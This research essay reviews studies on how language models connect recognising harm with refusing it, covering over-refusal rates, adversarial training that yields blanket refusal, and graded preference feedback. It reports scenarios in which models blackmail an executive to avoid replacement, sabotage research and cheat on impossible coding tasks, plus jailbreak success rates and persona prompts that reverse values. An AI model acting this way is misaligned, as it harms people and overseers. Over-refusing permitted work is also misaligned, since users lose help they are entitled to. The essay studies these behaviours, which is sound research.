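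Developers can also use the recognition and refusal signals without joining them. Weng and colleagues built Sentinel, a system that reads both signals before the model replies. It then either adds a reminder to be safe, helpful or both, or leaves the request unchanged. They tested it mainly on requests that the models had previously got wrong.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused again |
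|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Always a safety reminder | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Sentinel, recognition only | 39.9% | 74.3% |
| Sentinel, refusal only | 37.2% | 67.5% |
| Sentinel, both signals | 35.2% | 55.7% |

Using both signals worked better than using either alone, so each must contain information that the other lacks. If training made them identical, the second would no longer help to detect mistakes.

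Sentinel's measurements also suggest that models over-refuse partly because they misjudge how harmful a request is. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused had higher harm scores than harmless requests they answered, though lower scores than typical harmful requests. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that wrongly refused requests still fall closer to the harmless cluster. For example, a model may give a question about killing weeds a slightly raised harm score and then refuse it, which is far too strong a response.

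### Close coupling and blanket refusal

Strong coupling between recognising harm and refusing it doesn't guarantee that a model behaves well. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Mistral-7B on ordinary examples of helpful conversation and another adversarially, with a program that kept updating its attacks as the model learned to resist them. The table shows how each copy did against a fixed set of attacks and on safe requests from XSTest.

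| Training step | Adversarial: attacks that succeeded | Adversarial: safe requests refused | Ordinary: attacks that succeeded | Ordinary: safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

The adversarially trained model was safe at first only because it refused everything. As it became more useful, attacks began to work again. When Lan and colleagues designed new attacks for each stage, the attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500.

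Separate measurements tracked the coupling between harmfulness and refusal in matched training runs on the same base model. In the adversarial run, coupling was high early on, when the model resisted attacks but also refused safe requests. Coupling fell later, as the model became more useful but more vulnerable to attack. The ordinary run also reached low coupling, but its model was much easier to attack, so low coupling alone didn't predict how safe a model was.

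These measurements show how closely two internal signals overlap. A model that refuses everything can score highly on them, even though its response doesn't depend on what it has detected. By this report's definition, such a model is badly coupled, so researchers also need to check that the response weakens when the harm is smaller or absent.

HARC shows that strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing it inside a model needn't lead to blanket refusal. Its training brought the two directions closer together in the layers it targeted, and the smaller models refused fewer safe requests. One likely reason is that HARC penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless requests. The adversarial run also included ordinary conversation, but this evidently didn't prevent over-refusal at the start.

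### Whether separate learning is the cause

Models sometimes recognise a harm and fail to act on it, which was the joint-learning argument's first prediction. The timing also fits the argument, at least in OLMo-3, where moral content took shape in pretraining and refusal came later. But a model could have separate directions for recognising harm and refusing to help even if it learned them together, because they are different tasks. To summarise a crime report, for example, a model has to recognise the harm in it without refusing.

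Llama-3.1 is evidence against a simple version of the argument. It was also trained on text first and safety-tuned afterwards, yet its refusals depend on moral content much more broadly than OLMo-3's. The order of the two stages therefore can't explain the difference. The models also differ in their data, their tuning and much else, and the comparison can't show which of these was responsible.

HARC and LLM-VA both improved the link between recognising harm and refusing it long after pretraining, so developers can join the two later even if a model learned them at different times. Defenders of joint learning can reply that a link added so late is fragile, and the fact that 160 examples were enough to undo HARC supports them. But the study didn't include a model that had learned recognition and refusal together from the start, so we can't tell whether that model's link would have been harder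 to undo.

In a controlled comparison of jointly and separately trained copies of a model, researchers could count how many harmful examples it takes to undo each copy's refusals. If the separately trained copy stopped refusing after 160 examples and the jointly trained copy only after several thousand, the order of learning would matter a great deal. If both stopped at about the same point, developers would do better to concentrate on post-training.

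## How training data and training order could teach concern and proportion together

HARC and LLM-VA strengthened the link between recognising harm and refusing harmful requests in already-trained models. Developers could instead choose training material and its order so that a model learns how strongly to respond to each concern while it learns to recognise that concern. This approach depends on what pretraining and post-training can each teach.

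### How early a model learns what matters

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, followed the first 36,000 steps of pretraining in OLMo-2 1B, a smaller and older relative of OLMo-3. He trained probes on 37 copies of the model, saved 1,000 steps apart. One kind of probe was trained to distinguish sentences with a morally loaded word from neutral ones, such as a woman betraying someone from a woman greeting someone. Its average accuracy passed 70% by step 1,000. Another kind was trained to classify acts that are right or wrong depending on the context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Its accuracy passed 70% at about step 5,000, though the step ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how he divided the examples.

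This order may partly reflect how hard the sentences are. A program that only counts words classifies the first kind correctly 86% of the time but the second only 63%, so the fact that the model learned the second kind later doesn't by itself show that it had begun to understand context. A transfer test gives better evidence. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three kinds of context and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the same key words. In the finished model, the probe was right 85% of the time and the word counter 60%. During pretraining, the probe's accuracy on this test rose from near chance to 78% by step 5,000 and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000.

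By step 5,000 the model had read about 10 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text used to train the finished version. Teaching concern and strength together from the beginning would therefore have to start almost as soon as pretraining does. But these probes all tested yes-or-no distinctions. They show that the network distinguishes a betrayal from a greeting, but they don't show that it ranks a betrayal as less serious than a murder. Researchers could train probes to predict severity at the same 37 points. If severity became readable about as early as the moral words, pretraining would already provide most of what a proportionate response depends on, and the model would still have to learn to respond in proportion.

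### Why yes-or-no preferences teach strength poorly

Developers usually train reward models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which connects people's choices to a difference in scores. If two replies, A and B, have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability P that a judge prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so r_A − r_B = ln[P / (1 − P)].

Suppose 95% of judges prefer a courteous reply to a rude one. The reward gap is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. If 95% of judges also prefer a reply that refuses to help plan an assault over one that supplies the plan, the gap is again 2.94. The two gaps are equal, even though more is at stake in the second pair, because the gap depends only on the share of judges who prefer each reply.

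Equal reward gaps then produce equal changes in behavior. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the better reply by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the odds rise 19-fold in both pairs. A model that was initially equally likely to give either reply in each pair would then be rude one time in 20 and help with the assault just as often. Rescaling the rewards afterwards, which is roughly what Chun suggests for judges' scores, would change both gaps by the same factor, so they would stay equal.

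Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same objection using a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. They also prove that no method can always find the model a developer would like best if it uses only judgments of which reply is better. Suppose one candidate model has stopped being rude and another has stopped planning assaults. Two developers agree about which reply is better in every pair, but one cares more about rudeness and the other about assault. Their preference data are identical, so any training method must give both the same model, and one developer won't get the model they would like best.

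In practice the problem is less severe for small faults. Judges tend to disagree more about a slightly curt reply than about a very rude one, so their level of agreement is a rough guide to how serious a fault is. However, most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so the reward model has to estimate the level of agreement from the many related pairs it learns from. Agreement also can't distinguish between the gravest faults, such as helping with a threat and helping with a killing, because nearly everyone agrees about both.

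### Asking how much better

One remedy is to ask judges how strongly they prefer one reply to another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to use grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". One method treats each grade as a probability, for example 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "significantly better". If a judge marks the courteous reply as slightly better than the rude one, and the refusal as significantly better than the assault plan, the target gaps become ln 3 (about 1.10) and ln 19 (about 2.94).

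Somebody still has to pick those probabilities, whereas Afsharrad and colleagues have the reward model learn the scale. Their method places cut-off points along the range of reward gaps, so that a small gap counts as "slightly better" and a large one as "significantly better". Training adjusts the rewards and the cut-offs together to fit the judges' grades. On new pairs, the model predicted the strength of preference to within one grade about 85% of the time. This is a lenient standard, because confusing "better" with "significantly better" counts as a success. The grades also have a ceiling, so a judge might reasonably give the top grade both for avoiding a vicious insult and for refusing to plan an assault.

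Amounts of money have no such ceiling. Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one reply with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. Each judgement took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice between replies. In a simple test, people compared models that differed on only three requests. Training on the amounts identified the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain choices.

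The researchers then trained a real model, Mistral-7B, in both ways.

| Replies that matched people's preference | Trained on plain choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The overall success rate hardly changed, but the model trained on amounts did better where people cared more and worse on style. A model that gives too much weight to small faults and too little to large ones needs this kind of change.

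However, the amounts measure how good an answer is, not how morally serious the matter is. In one high-value example, someone asked about data structures and got an error message. People also say what a reply is worth to them, although the reply may hurt someone else. The amounts could also reflect the bias towards vivid victims that Bloom describes.

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that infers the strength of a preference without asking judges for a grade. It uses signals such as how quickly a judge decides, because fast choices often reflect strong preferences. These signals are easy to collect, but a judge can reject a crude insult as quickly as an assault plan, so speed probably has much the same weakness as agreement when used to measure moral gravity.

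Graded feedback leaves pretraining unchanged and makes later training on how strongly to respond more informative, so it isn't joint learning in the developmental sense. Researchers could still use it to test the joint-learning argument indirectly by applying it to harms of known severity. If the model then responded proportionately even to reworded and unfamiliar harms, the limited information in yes-or-no choices would explain the original failures better than the order of training would.

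### Slogans, fables and Darwin

The kind of text might matter as well as its timing. "Stealing is wrong" names a concern but not how serious it is, whereas a story about a theft can show what the victim lost and how angry the neighbours were. Reblitz-Richardson took the copy of OLMo-2 1B from step 1,000 and trained it further on one of three kinds of text: a long series of repeated moral statements; fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen; or, as a non-moral control, writing by Charles Darwin.

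He then trained probes to detect moral content in each version's activations and recorded how much random noise he had to add to the activations to push the probes' accuracy below 60% at each layer. A representation is *fragile* if a small amount of noise is enough.

| Text | Highest probe accuracy | Average noise needed | Layers with signs of fragility, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated moral statements | 75% | 5.63 | 10 |
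| Darwin | 75% | 6.94 | 7 |
| Fables and fairy tales | 74% | 7.38 | 6 |

The experiment gives some reason to think that training on moral statements makes a model's values less sturdy, but almost none to think that training on stories makes them sturdier. Darwin is the right comparison, and the stories scored only 0.44 above it, while the moral statements scored 1.31 below it. Each kind of text had only one training run, so a difference of 0.44 could easily be chance.

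Even the damage looks smaller after correcting for the size of the activations. Activations in the version trained on slogans were about 10% smaller on average, so the same amount of noise disturbed them more. When Reblitz-Richardson allowed for this, the gap between slogans and stories shrank by about two-thirds, and its uncertainty range only just excluded zero.

Repetition might also explain why the representations were fragile. The model nearly memorised the moral statements, and the experiment didn't include repeated statements on a non-moral subject. Thousands of sentences like "Copper is a metal" might have made the representations just as fragile. To test whether repetition or moral content was the cause, researchers could compare repetitive and varied text on both moral and non-moral subjects.

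This experiment varied the training material but not the order in which the model learned concern and strength. It also measured only whether the network represented moral content, not how strongly it would respond. Still, fables connect a wrong to its consequences, so defenders of joint learning might have hoped that training on them would show a clearer advantage over training on Darwin. The amount of training text was small, at about 250,000 tokens of stories.

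### Putting values into pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger doses. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, considers a harmful action such as deceiving its developers, and decides against it. Across thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, this model chose the harmful one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. On scenarios with no matching documents, the figures were 6% and 40%.

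Both models then went through the same post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other model. So pretraining data can still affect a model's behavior after post-training.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents appeared. After post-training, a model that had received them throughout pretraining chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that received them only in a short final stage. This suggests that starting early makes little difference, but the first model also received roughly ten times as many of the documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

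The documents show a concern together with a response to it, as defenders of joint learning recommend. The study shows that more moral material before post-training helps, but it can't show that joining concerns and responses helps, because no model was trained on them separately. Its two-option questions also don't measure proportion, because a model that treated a white lie and a coup as equally serious could still get every answer right.

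OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less encouraging attempt to repeat the result. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and post-training when a developer continues training a model on selected documents. In 2026, the researchers took a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, and another on a similar amount about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, programming and other subjects, without any safety training.

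On questions like those in the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs at the top. In more varied conversations, the two copies trained on extra documents mostly scored about the same as each other, and as well as or better than the third. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment problems more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in the story responded to them. If so, the model learned to notice a concern from the documents but learned most of its response elsewhere. This weakens the case for teaching values by showing concerns together with good responses, because stories with bad responses often worked as well. The objection applies mainly to situations unlike the documents, because the AI's behaviour in the stories did matter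 on questions similar to them.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses midtraining to teach compassion for animals. It compares long documents, such as institutional reports, with question-and-answer pairs on similar content, to see which generalises better. It does not compare learning concern and proportion together with learning them separately. A test of that would also need to keep the content similar across conditions.

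### How much later tuning it takes to undo early training

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to jobs. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and another describes dispatchers who always hire the cheapest crews. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of the charter documents. They then tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice.

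When the two policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 (2%) of the tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter, the model followed it only 13% of the time. Undoing HARC took about as many examples. In conversation, the model could still recall the charter, and it stated a preference for following rules about as often as before.

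The model had some reason to change, even though this looks like extreme brittleness. Only the 164 examples gave any evidence of which policy its trainers wanted, since the other 8,028 in the tuning data contained no information about it. Concerns that appear throughout a model's pretraining may also be harder to change than the one in these documents, which was fairness between crews in an imaginary port.

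Baines and colleagues also raised the price of the crew that the charter required. A model tuned only on the ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew as the price rose. After the 164 conflicting examples, the model chose it less and less often as the price rose. Varying the price is a useful way to measure moral intensity because it shows how much a model will give up for a concern, which a count of refusals doesn't.

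In another version, the researchers used reinforcement learning and let a smaller model reason before it chose. It often considered the charter before picking the cheaper crew anyway, and sometimes quoted phrases it could have seen only in midtraining. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. If it was ignoring them, this is another case of a model recognising a concern without responding to it.

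All these models learned the charter first and how to act as dispatchers later. The experiment is therefore a good test of how well early training lasts, but it has no model trained on both at once for comparison. It may also help explain the earlier disagreement, because documents seem to help most when later tuning supports them, and OpenAI's replication had no safety training.

### Teaching the reasons for an action

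Anthropic had more success when it taught a model why some actions are better than others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed the company's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%.

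They repeated the training with replies in which the assistant also discussed the ethics of what it was doing. The assistant turned down the harmful option in both sets of replies, but this time the rate fell to about 3%. With roughly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

An even smaller set of examples, three million tokens in total, matched the effect of 85 million tokens of the scenarios. In these examples, the user, rather than the model, faced the temptation to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The user asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer. The quality of the answers was essential. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for its character and conduct, the rate was 19%.

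These results give some support to Lazar's hypothesis that better moral reasoning improves conduct, since training the model to give other people good advice also changed its own conduct. They are also the closest thing to evidence for joint learning within post-training. An example that gives reasons connects what matters in a situation to what the assistant does about it, a connection the model would have to infer if the example showed only the right action.

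But the replies with reasons came from a model that the researchers had told to think about its values, and they may have been better in other ways too. All of this training took place after pretraining, so if anything it suggests that developers can teach the connection late, provided that the examples explain it. The tests also didn't measure proportion, so a model that never blackmailed anyone but treated minor rudeness as serious misconduct would have scored perfectly.

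### Training a character

Lazar says character training assumes that character "gives you the right kind of generalization". An honest person, for instance, doesn't need a separate rule for each kind of lie. Lazar leaves open whether learning general principles of moral reasoning helps to form such a character.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on documents about its principles and stories in which AIs behave admirably. A large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller set of experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers think Claude had been falling back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave, because its safety training was mostly ordinary conversation and didn't cover acting as an agent.

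Another of their results shows why the character matters. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A name is morally irrelevant, so this is a clear case of brittle values, and it fits the persona account of brittleness.

A model's character should also extend to rules it has read about but never practised. Baines and colleagues tested something similar by tuning models on five clauses of the charter and leaving out two. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time with midtraining on the whole charter, and 19% without it. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The midtraining helped, but a model that follows an unpractised rule only about half the time doesn't seem to have a very settled character.

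In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a model's character with reinforcement learning instead of documents, rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report that the model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and that the improvements persisted when users pressured the model.

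This is good evidence that post-training can broadly improve conduct, which counts against the idea that anything learned at that stage must be shallow. It doesn't test joint learning, because that would require a second model that learned to recognise the relevant concerns in one stage and how strongly to act on them in another. The same limit applies to the documents about Claude. Both methods add more or better moral training, which could work whether or not the order matters.

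### A controlled test of training order

To test the effect of training order, researchers could train several copies of a network on the same material for the same computing time, changing only when each part appears. Ordinary text already teaches both concern and how strong it should be, so it would be better to use an invented world, as Baines and colleagues did. Suppose people in this world keep their memories in lanterns. Dimming someone's lantern erases their memory of an afternoon, and breaking it erases their memory of childhood.

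One set of documents would explain what each act does to its victim. Another would show people responding to each act as strongly as it warrants, from speaking sharply to giving up their livelihood to prevent it. Four copies of the network would then train on these documents in different orders.

| Copy | Order of the documents |
|---|---|
| Paired | Each act, followed immediately by a fitting response |
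| Mixed | All the documents in random order |
| Concern first | All the acts, then all the responses |
| Strength first | All the responses, then all the acts |

The strength-first copy is necessary because material that comes later in training can have more influence. In Tice and colleagues' untuned models, documents had the largest effect when they came late. Without this copy, researchers might mistake the effect of order for a benefit or harm of separate learning. The mixed copy would show whether it's enough to learn both parts during the same period, or whether each concern has to appear alongside its response.

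All four copies would then get the same basic training as assistants, with no mention of lanterns. Before comparing the copies, researchers would check that they all recognise the harms equally well. To measure how strongly a copy responds to a harm, researchers could offer it increasing profits for harming someone and record the amount at which it accepts. A well-coupled copy would require a larger profit when the harm was worse.

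Researchers would then create new cases by describing the same harms in bland language, moving them to new settings, and adding acts for which the documents included no response. They would also include harmless acts that sound bad, such as dimming a lantern at its owner's request, to identify any copy that refuses everything.

In the last stage, researchers would tune each copy further, first on something unrelated, such as programming. They would then train separate versions on 40, 160 or 640 examples in which an assistant takes the money regardless of the harm, and record how many examples it takes before the price a copy sets no longer rises with the severity of the harm. They should run the whole experiment at least three times for each training order, because a difference between single runs might be chance.

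If the joint-learning argument is right, the paired copy should do better than both staged copies on new cases, and its training should take more examples to undo. If the mixed copy does equally well, learning the two parts in the same period is enough. If all four copies fail at about the same rate, the order of learning matters little, at least for harms like these. Researchers could also replace the documents about responses with preferences, using yes-or-no choices for half the copies and graded ones for the rest. If graded feedback helped much more than pairing, developers would know to change what they ask judges before changing the order of training.

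The network would have to be large enough to learn from documents. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had no effect on the behaviour of a Gemma model with four billion weights, so one with at least 12 billion would be a safer choice. The simplest plan is to start from a pretrained network. But such a network would already have learned about real harms and how people react to them, and it could apply that learning to the lanterns. This would help the staged copies, so finding no difference would be weak evidence about models that learn everything from scratch.

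Training each copy from scratch would avoid most of that problem if researchers also staged the ordinary moral text, but it would take far more computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Training three models for each of four orders would take about 240,000 hours at that size, so it makes sense to start with the version that needs less computing.

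## How far the comparison with human development holds

Until someone runs the lantern experiment, much of the case for joint learning rests on a comparison with children. Some parts of that comparison are much stronger than others.

### Children react first

Infants comfort people in distress well before they can understand what makes an act wrong. Language models, by contrast, begin to form moral concepts early in pretraining, before they have any settled behavior.

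Like models, children seem to learn in stages, reacting to distress first, judging harms later and learning proportion last. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* instead describes socialisation as activating concern and strength of response together. In the lantern experiment, the copy that reads about strong responses before it reads about the acts learns more like a child than the paired copy does. The paired copy might still do best, but not because it learned as children do.

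Some of a model's reactions form early, during pretraining. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same model before post-training. The two versions had similar preferences among 64 activities, which ranged from formatting spreadsheets to helping someone defraud elderly people. The main difference was that the post-trained model ranked harmful activities lower. So post-training strengthened the response to harm, as the staged account predicts, but pretraining had already formed most of the preferences.

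*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han et al., 2026) supports the same conclusion. Han and colleagues trained models to move through a text maze where one emoji earned a reward and another a penalty, then found a direction in the models' activations that corresponded to penalised routes. Adding this direction made a model describe itself more negatively, express more doubt about its answers and refuse more requests. It had the same effects on models that had not been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have connected the maze to an existing scale of good and bad. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining supplies only concepts and post-training supplies the reactions.

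The more serious problem with the comparison is that a model doesn't act during pretraining. In Hoffman's account, the child has just made someone cry. A network in pretraining only predicts sentences about people who make each other cry, and nobody suffers when it gets one wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues note that people operate as agents from birth, whereas a model first learns to generate text and only later takes on the role of the Assistant. The model does act in post-training, but anyone it harms there is usually imaginary. Reordering the training documents wouldn't give it the experience of hurting someone.

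### Refusal as a measure of strength

Much of the evidence about how strongly models respond to harm comes from refusals, and a developer decides roughly where refusal should begin. Suppose the line is at 6 on a ten-point scale of harm. A model that follows this policy perfectly will help with a request at 5 and refuse requests at 7 and 10 in the same way. Refusing both in the same way isn't a fault in the model's coupling, since the policy doesn't require a graded response. By contrast, a child who felt equally bad about taking a biscuit and breaking someone's arm would have a real problem.

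Experiments on refusal directions therefore show whether a model applies a policy to the harms it detects, but little about whether it responds in proportion to their severity. The same is true of the GPT models' frequent refusals to help people evade unjust rules, since a model that follows a rigid policy may still differ in how serious it judges different harms to be.

Other behaviour is more graded. When Lazar wanted help finding people who had asked online how to get round unjust or absurd rules, OpenAI's Codex refused. Claude was also reluctant, but it explained why and became less reluctant when he answered its concerns. The degree of reluctance, or the firmness of a warning, would be a closer measure of moral intensity than a count of refusals. So the comparison is loose here, partly because researchers have mostly measured what is easiest to count.

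### One childhood and many copies

Early brain injuries seem to do more moral damage than late ones, which matters because a person goes through early childhood only once. A developer, however, can retrain a saved copy of a model on different data. The same program can adjust the weights at any stage, so a model need not have a sensitive period, though it could have one if early training made some later changes difficult.

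The evidence so far suggests that later training often changes a model's values too easily. A few contrary examples made Baines and colleagues' model largely abandon its charter. Brazilek and Seawell (2026) report in *Helpfulness Hurts* that post-training weakened compassion values taught in midtraining, by different amounts in different domains. By contrast, E.V.R.'s moral reasoning survived a brain injury in adulthood. Early training may therefore protect a model's values less durably than a good childhood protects a person's. But Anthropic's training on reasons suggests that a developer who finds a weak link can repair it late.

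Copying also makes a weak link between concern and response more dangerous. A fraudster who fools one nurse still has to fool the others, and the first may be suspicious next time. An attacker can try thousands of prompts on copies of an open model, none of which remembers the last attempt, and then use the best prompt on every copy in use. Even if the model's link were as strong as a person's, its values would be easier to exploit.

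A single network can also play several characters with different values. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks, then found a direction in its activations that predicted its choices. When the model was playing its usual Assistant character, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower along this direction than harmless ones. When a prompt told it to play an evil character, they scored 1.15 points higher. The network used the same signal in both cases, but the order of harmful and harmless tasks was reversed. People's values can change too, but a one-sentence instruction doesn't normally reverse them. Tightly coupling a model's concern to its response therefore isn't enough to keep its values stable if a change of character can reverse the response.

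### What could stand in for affect

A state's *functional role* is what causes it and what it changes. Pain makes people pull away from a hot pan, and it also hurts. Researchers can look for the functional role in a model without settling whether the model feels anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, makes this distinction by describing models that behave as though they have wellbeing while allowing that they may not be conscious.

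In Hoffman's and Blair's theories, affect arises when someone notices a harm, grows with the severity of the harm, and holds the person back. A model wouldn't need a body or a childhood to have a signal that did this.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such signals, though not specifically moral ones. They had Claude write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, such as fear, anger or calm, without naming the emotion in the story. They then used the activations on these stories to compute a direction for each emotion, called an *emotion vector*.

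These vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams strengthened the "terrified" signal, although the user was just as cheerful. Responding to the danger in a situation is part of what a stand-in for affect would have to do.

The vectors also affect the model's behavior. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to 0%. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate"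 vector strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time with it strongly amplified. The model's written reasoning could look composed even when the added desperation had led it to cheat.

Suppressing the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common, and the model wrote confidently, with few moral reservations. This looks a little like Blair's brake on violence, since removing an uneasy state removed some restraint. But the effects don't follow a simple scale from good feeling to bad, because the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. Strong anger did too, but only because the model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage.

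Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubt that these states are emotions even in the functional sense. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions, prepares the body to act and lasts for a while. They say that Claude's vectors only alter what the model writes, like any other feature of the context, and that each pass through the network has a fixed structure. But within that structure, how much each token draws on earlier ones depends on the activations, so an emotion vector could in principle redirect attention. Nobody has shown that it does so in the way fear does. Their objection about duration has better support, because Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character and found no convincing evidence of one.

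They also found that the model uses the same vectors for itself, the user and characters in stories. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that this counts against treating the vectors as the model's own pleasant or unpleasant states, since believing that someone is sad is different from being sad. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly suggests that a model may inherit the relations among fear, anger and shame from human text without acquiring any emotions of its own.

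For Hoffman's theory, it matters more whether another person's distress produces a reaction in the model. There is a hint that it might. During one speaker's turn, the model represents the other speaker's emotion along a separate direction, which seems to include something about how the current speaker might react. This is closer to empathy than simply labeling the emotion would be, but the researchers didn't test whether it keeps the model from harming anyone.

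Intensity is also less well established than the difference between good and bad. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two small open models. The main pattern matched human ratings of how pleasant emotions are about as well as it had in Claude (correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, against 0.81). The correlation for *arousal*, or how intense an emotion is, was at most 0.45, against 0.66 in Claude, and fell to 0.21 or less when the researchers used stories written by the other model. Arousal isn't the same as moral intensity, since someone can calmly refuse to take part in a crime. But a stand-in for affect would still need a reliable scale of strength.

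The preference direction found by Gilg and colleagues is in some ways a better candidate. Adding it to one task and subtracting it from the other moved Gemma's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%, and it could also override refusals. But Williams points out that steering had no effect in a larger model, and that removing the direction left Gemma's ordinary choices almost unchanged. Gemma therefore doesn't seem to need the direction in order to choose.

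Behaviour that looks like distaste may also come from a model simply having learned which requests are inappropriate. Williams describes an experiment for *AI Wellbeing* in which models could end a conversation whenever they liked. They tended to do so more often in the kinds of conversation they said made them less happy, though the pattern was much stronger in some models than in others. A model that had learned only which requests are inappropriate might both leave such a conversation and report unhappiness.

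One test of whether a signal works like affect, which none of these studies included, is to give a model requests of increasing severity, check that the signal rises with them, and then hold the signal constant. If the model's response stopped following severity, the signal would be supplying information about harm that influences the response, much as Blair thinks the amygdala does. If the response still followed severity, the signal would be a by-product.

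### Moral judgement without feeling

*Sentimentalism* is the view that moral judgement rests on emotion. Lazar asks whether a system that makes competent moral judgements without feeling anything would be a counterexample. He also asks whether it would support sentimentalism if a model's moral judgements turned out to depend on circuits that work like emotions.

A sentimentalist can answer the supposed counterexample by arguing that the model's competence depends on human emotions. Models learn from people who were outraged, ashamed and sorry, and may be predicting what such people would say. Similarly, someone born without a sense of smell could read thousands of perfume reviews and learn to predict which new scents people will find sickly, but that wouldn't show that judging perfume has nothing to do with smell.

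A critic can answer that moral judgements come with reasons. A model can explain why a new kind of fraud is wrong by pointing out who loses their savings and who deceived them, and the explanation is just as good if nobody is angry. Researchers could test the borrowing reply by training a model on text with the emotional reactions removed. If the model still judged unfamiliar cases well, it would be harder to argue that its judgements depended on other people's feelings. Removing all emotion from human writing would be very difficult, though, because even a dry legal code reflects what its drafters cared about.

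Sentimentalists can cite the emotion vectors in support of their view. In one transcript, the "angry" signal rose while Claude considered a request to get young, low-income people to spend more on a gambling-like game, and fell as it refused. The researchers picked this example from transcripts where the signal was especially strong, so it doesn't show that anger usually accompanies refusal, let alone causes it.

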